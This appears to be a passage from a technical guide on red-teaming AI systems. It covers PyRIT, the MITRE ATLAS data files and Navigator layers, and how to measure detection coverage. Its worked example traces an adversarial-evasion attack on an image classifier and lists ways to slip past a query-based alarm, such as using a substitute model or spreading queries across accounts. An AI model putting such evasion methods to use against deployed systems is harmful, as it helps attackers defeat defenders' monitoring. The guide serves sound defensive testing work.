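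Unlike Counterfit, PyRIT is under active development. Rubinlake dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026, and the tool's download page (Microsoft's *PyRIT*) listed version 1.2.1 in early December. PyRIT can now connect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and can test whole applications through a web browser. Microsoft also built it into a commercial service, the AI Red Teaming Agent, which tests AI agents as well as models (Microsoft, 2025).

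Neither PyRIT's download page nor Arsenal's documentation mentions a connection between PyRIT and Caldera, and MITRE does not include PyRIT among the libraries Arsenal uses. A team could probably build a simple connection itself. PyRIT has a command-line scanner, which a new Caldera ability could start after an earlier step finds a chatbot. The team would have to write the code that passes the chatbot's address to PyRIT, and someone would still have to review the scores.

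## Using the ATLAS data and recording results in the Navigator

After a run, the tester has Caldera's operation report and Counterfit's log. To compare the results with other tests, the tester records them against the ATLAS matrix by technique identifier. MITRE publishes these identifiers, with the rest of the catalogue, in two GitHub repositories.

### Choosing a data file

The main repository is atlas-data. Its central file, ATLAS.yaml, uses YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read. The file contains the case studies and the matrix, with its tactics, techniques and mitigations. The repository also has schemas, which define a valid entry. The ATLAS website uses one of these to check the case studies that users upload, according to the copy of MITRE's guide at Ecosyste.ms.

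The second repository, atlas-navigator-data, contains the STIX files and the ready-made Navigator layers. A team needs it if the team's threat-intelligence software already reads STIX, or if the team wants to draw the matrix. For most other purposes, the YAML file is better because it is more complete.

Older scripts may not work with the newest YAML files. MITRE's guide gives a Python example that looks up the first item in a list called "matrices". The example would fail on the 2026.07 file from MITRE ATLAS (2026), which has a single entry called "matrix" instead and stores the tactics separately under their identifiers. The new layout makes it easier to find a tactic by its identifier. The new files also have the release in their names, as in ATLAS-2026.05.yaml, so a script can keep using one release until someone changes it.

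### How ATLAS looks in STIX

A STIX file is a list of objects, each with a type. ATLAS uses the same types as ATT&CK, as the threat-intelligence software company dogesec shows in a guide to release 4.7.0.

| In ATLAS | STIX type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The whole release | x-mitre-collection | Lists the other objects |
| Matrix | x-mitre-matrix | Puts the tactics in order |
| Tactic | x-mitre-tactic | Defines a column |
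| Technique or sub-technique | attack-pattern | Describes a method of attack |
| Mitigation | course-of-action | Describes a defence |

Here is a shortened entry for Active Scanning, the technique of probing a victim's systems for information:

```json
{
  "type": "attack-pattern",
  "name": "Active Scanning",
  "external_references": [{"external_id": "AML.T0006"}],
  "kill_chain_phases": [{"phase_name": "reconnaissance"}]
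}
```

The last field places the technique in the Reconnaissance column. A sub-technique has the same type, plus an extra field that marks it as a sub-technique.

Separate relationship objects connect the entries. For example, a "subtechnique-of" relationship runs from Journals and Conference Proceedings (AML.T0000.000) to AML.T0000, the technique of searching a victim's published research. A "mitigates" relationship runs from a mitigation to a technique. After a successful attack, a program can list the mitigations ATLAS suggests by following these links backwards from the technique used.

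Programs should match entries by their ATLAS identifiers, because the long identifiers that STIX gives every object have not always stayed the same. The Reconnaissance tactic has one STIX identifier in a sample from June 2024 and another in the 4.7.0 file from that October. Its ATLAS identifier is AML.TA0002 in both.

### Case studies and technique maturity

The main STIX file for 4.7.0 contains no case studies. MITRE has put some of them in separate STIX files, in a folder called opencti-bundles. ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF*, a guide to importing ATLAS into a commercial threat-intelligence platform, uses one source for the techniques and another for these case studies. According to the guide, a typical import produces eight reports. ATLAS already had 13 case studies in July 2022, according to MITRE's release notes, so anyone who needs the full set should use the YAML file.

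A program that uses the separate files to count criminal attacks can also overcount if it includes every entry with the STIX type "incident". In ThreatQuotient's sample, a Microsoft red-team exercise has that type, although it is labeled a "research-finding" in a more detailed field.

Technique maturity helps to separate real attacks from research. MITRE added this field to ATLAS.yaml in release 5.0.0, with three levels:

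- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The Microsoft red team's attack on its own cloud-resource model is evidence for the middle level, and the attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system is evidence for the highest. A team with little time could start with the "Realized" techniques, but one real incident is enough for that label, so the label does not show how common a technique is. A technique that has only worked in research may also be easy to use against a particular company.

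It is unclear whether the current STIX files include the maturity field. In its release notes, MITRE mentions the field only for the YAML file, and the 4.7.0 STIX file is older than the field. A team that wants to filter by maturity can use the YAML file or the filter on the ATLAS website instead.

### The Knowledge Graph and the ATLAS Agent

Some questions involve several of these links at once, such as which mitigations apply to at least three techniques in a particular case study. A defender would have to write a script to answer this from the YAML file. The ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which Cunningham and Dotter describe as an interactive way to explore and query the catalogue, is meant for such questions. A knowledge graph represents entries as points and the relationships between them as lines, so a query can follow a chain of connections.

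According to MITRE ATLAS, the ATLAS Agent, still a plan in May 2026, would answer questions using the Knowledge Graph. This should help people who don't know the catalogue's terms to search it. But AI agents can misread a question or give a wrong identifier, so users should check the ATLAS website before putting any technique the agent names in a report.

### What the Navigator draws

The ATT&CK Navigator, the original version of the tool, can also display ATLAS. It has accepted STIX files from other catalogues since version 4.8.0, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Releases* (2022).

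The Navigator needs only a few fields to draw the matrix, and dogesec lists them in a second guide. The matrix object must list the tactics in column order. Each tactic needs an identifier and a short name, and each technique must include the short name of its tactic. Sub-techniques also need a field that marks them as sub-techniques and a link to their parent. If any of these is missing, the Navigator may leave out part of the matrix without showing an error, so anyone who makes their own STIX file should check that every column and technique appears.

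A layer is a JSON file. It records the version of the file format and the catalogue it belongs to, followed by the user's scores, colours and comments for each technique. It can also include a legend.

Users choose the colours, so the same colour can mean different things in different layers, and a layer without a legend is easy to misread. For example, MITRE publishes a layer that shows what changed between two releases of the ATT&CK catalogue, with orange for techniques that another entry has replaced and white for those that stayed the same. In another team's layer, orange might mean a failed test.

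Since July 2022, MITRE's page for each case study has also had a button for downloading a layer that highlights the techniques in that attack (MITRE ATLAS (2022)). A team can open this layer next to its own results to see which steps of a known attack it has tested. This is often more useful than looking for gaps across the whole matrix, because the steps belong to one plausible attack.

Almanac puts the Navigator inside Caldera, so the user can see the matrix and the attack steps in one place. The user still has to check the results before scoring a technique.

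### Recording a run of ML Model Evader

Suppose a team runs the ML Model Evader profile with HopSkipJump. The table matches the run's main steps to ATLAS techniques. The matches are based on an interpretation of what the abilities do, so the team should compare them with the labels in its own copy of Arsenal.

| What happened | ATLAS technique | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Caldera scanned the network | Active Scanning | AML.T0006 |
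| It found a TorchServe server and its models | Discover AI Artifacts | AML.T0007 |
| It could send inputs to a model | AI Model Inference API Access | AML.T0040 |
| HopSkipJump altered an image | Craft Adversarial Data | AML.T0043 |
| The model misclassified the image | Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 |

Arsenal's searches for model files would also come under Discover AI Artifacts, so these five techniques cover all ten of its abilities reasonably well.

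In this example, the network scan set off an alarm while it was still running, but nobody noticed the later steps. The team gives a technique 1 if there was no alarm, 2 if the alarm came after the step had finished and 3 if it came during the step. Techniques that the team did not test have no score. The main part of the layer would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "ML Model Evader on the test network",
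  "description": "ATLAS 2026.05. 1 = no alarm, 2 = late, 3 = in time",
  "techniques": [
    {"techniqueID": "AML.T0006", "score": 3,
     "comment": "Alarm during port scan"},
    {"techniqueID": "AML.T0007", "score": 1,
     "comment": "Found TorchServe on port 8081"},
    {"techniqueID": "AML.T0040", "score": 1,
     "comment": "Model accepted queries"},
    {"techniqueID": "AML.T0043", "score": 1,
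     "comment": "HopSkipJump, 2,550 queries"},
    {"techniqueID": "AML.T0015", "score": 1,
     "comment": "70 of 100 images misclassified"}
  ]
}
```

The easiest way to make a complete file is to save an empty layer from the Navigator and then add the techniques, because the saved layer already has the version fields and catalogue name filled in. The comments matter as much as the scores because they record what the team would need to repeat the test.

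Release 2026.05 has 101 techniques, according to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of MITRE's data file. The run therefore covered:

$$\frac{5}{101} \approx 5\%$$

The team could raise this figure by running more of the supplied attacks. Copycat CNN would add Exfiltration via AI Inference API. ML Model Thief would add AI Artifact Collection and Exfiltration via Cyber Means, but its ordinary steps have ATT&CK labels, so the team would have to enter the ATLAS ones by hand. That makes eight techniques, or about 8% of the matrix, so Arsenal leaves more than nine-tenths of it untested however the team counts.

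Many techniques may not apply to the system, so the low percentage does not mean that the test was poor. For example, an image classifier with no connection to a language model does not need to be tested for prompt injection. If only 40 of the 101 techniques apply, five is 12.5% of them. The team should then list the techniques it left out and explain why, because otherwise it could raise the figure by excluding the difficult ones.

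### What a coloured cell shows

In the example, all five cells have a colour, but only one records an alarm. A manager who sees only the colours could easily conclude that the company can defend itself against all five techniques.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied the same problem in ATT&CK, where teams often colour a technique green because they have a rule for detecting it. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can show the same green cell and have very different defences. Her example is an attacker who creates a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at a set time. The attacker can do this by typing a command, using PowerShell or editing the Windows registry directly, and a rule that detects one method may miss the others.

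The centre therefore counts these methods, which it calls implementations. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's implementation coverage is 2/8. The centre also scores each rule on robustness, which is how hard the rule is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one filename may be precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file.

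The centre has built a calculator that works out these scores from a team's detection rules. In a test on 144 rules for Windows security logs, CTID's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* found that technique labels alone did not show how deep or good the coverage was. The calculator uses ATT&CK techniques and Windows data, so it cannot score defences against attacks on AI models, but a team can apply the same ideas to ATLAS by hand.

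An attacker could carry out the Craft Adversarial Data technique with HopSkipJump or the Boundary attack, both of which send the model many similar pictures. The attacker could also steal the model file and alter the picture offline, or build the picture against a substitute model. An alarm for many similar queries might detect the first two methods, but it would miss the other two because the service would receive only the finished picture. The implementation coverage on this short list is 2/4, even though the Navigator would show one fully coloured cell.

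An attacker could weaken a per-account limit by spreading the queries over many accounts. That alarm also might not be very precise, because a customer who sends frames from a video would produce many similar pictures too. The team can record these weaknesses in a comment in the layer. It can also score the sub-techniques separately, so that a test of Black-Box Optimization does not colour the cell for White-Box Optimization.

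### Keeping track of releases

A percentage also depends on the release, because the catalogue has grown quickly. The 5.0.0 counts come from MITRE's release notes. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, takes its 5.1.0 counts from MITRE's changelog. The 4.7.0 counts are dogesec's, from the STIX file, and the 5.5.0 counts come from ThreatConnect, another security company. For 2026.05, CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques and sub-techniques together. The last column shows what share of each release the same five techniques would cover.

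| Release | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Share covered by five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7.0 | October 2024 | 14 | 52 | 39 | None in STIX | 9.6% |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | 7.6% |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | 6.0% |
| 5.5.0 | Early 2026 | 16 | 97 | 58 | Not given | 5.2% |
| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 | 5.0% |

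A team that repeated the same test with each release would see its coverage fall by almost half even if its defences didn't change. Much of the growth is in areas that Arsenal doesn't test. The new techniques in 5.0.0, for example, include planting false information in an AI agent's memory and stealing data through the agent's tools.

Many technique names have also changed from "ML" to "AI". For example, Evade ML Model is now Evade AI Model. The two tactics specific to AI still began with "ML" in version 4.7.0. A layer can use a tactic's short name to identify the column a score belongs to. If that short name changed with the full one, an old layer may no longer colour the right cell.

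Other changes affect what a technique covers. In version 5.0.0, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. An old score for a test of one chatbot plugin could now appear under a name that suggests a much broader test of an AI agent.

MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and replaced numbers such as 5.5.0 with the year and month. The YAML file still contains a number in the old style, currently 6.0.0, but this is the version of the file format and is easy to mistake for the release after 5.5.0. The dates inside the file don't reliably identify the release either, since the 2026.05 and 2026.07 files both have a modification date of 27 May 2026.

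Other products can fall behind ATLAS releases. ThreatConnect moved from ATLAS 4.9.1 straight to 5.5.0, so for a time its users were labelling reports with an old catalogue. MISP builds its collection from the files in atlas-navigator-data, so any delay in updating those files would also affect MISP users.

It is not clear that MITRE always updates the STIX files at the same time as the YAML. They are in separate repositories, and the version field in the 4.7.0 STIX file just contains "0.1", with the real release number in the description. A more reliable check is to count the techniques:

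```python
import json

with open("stix-atlas.json") as f:
    objects = json.load(f)["objects"]

techniques = [o for o in objects
              if o["type"] == "attack-pattern"
              and not o.get("x_mitre_is_subtechnique")]
print(len(techniques))
```

For release 2026.05, the result should be 101. A different number could mean that the STIX file comes from another release or still includes entries MITRE has withdrawn.

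Every layer's description should therefore name its ATLAS release, and the team should keep a copy of the STIX file it used. The ATT&CK Navigator can move an ATT&CK layer to a newer release, but MITRE ATT&CK left this function out for other catalogues when it added support for them. A team that uses the Navigator for ATLAS may therefore have to update its layers by hand. It should compare the old and new entries for each technique it scored, and retest any technique whose meaning has changed.
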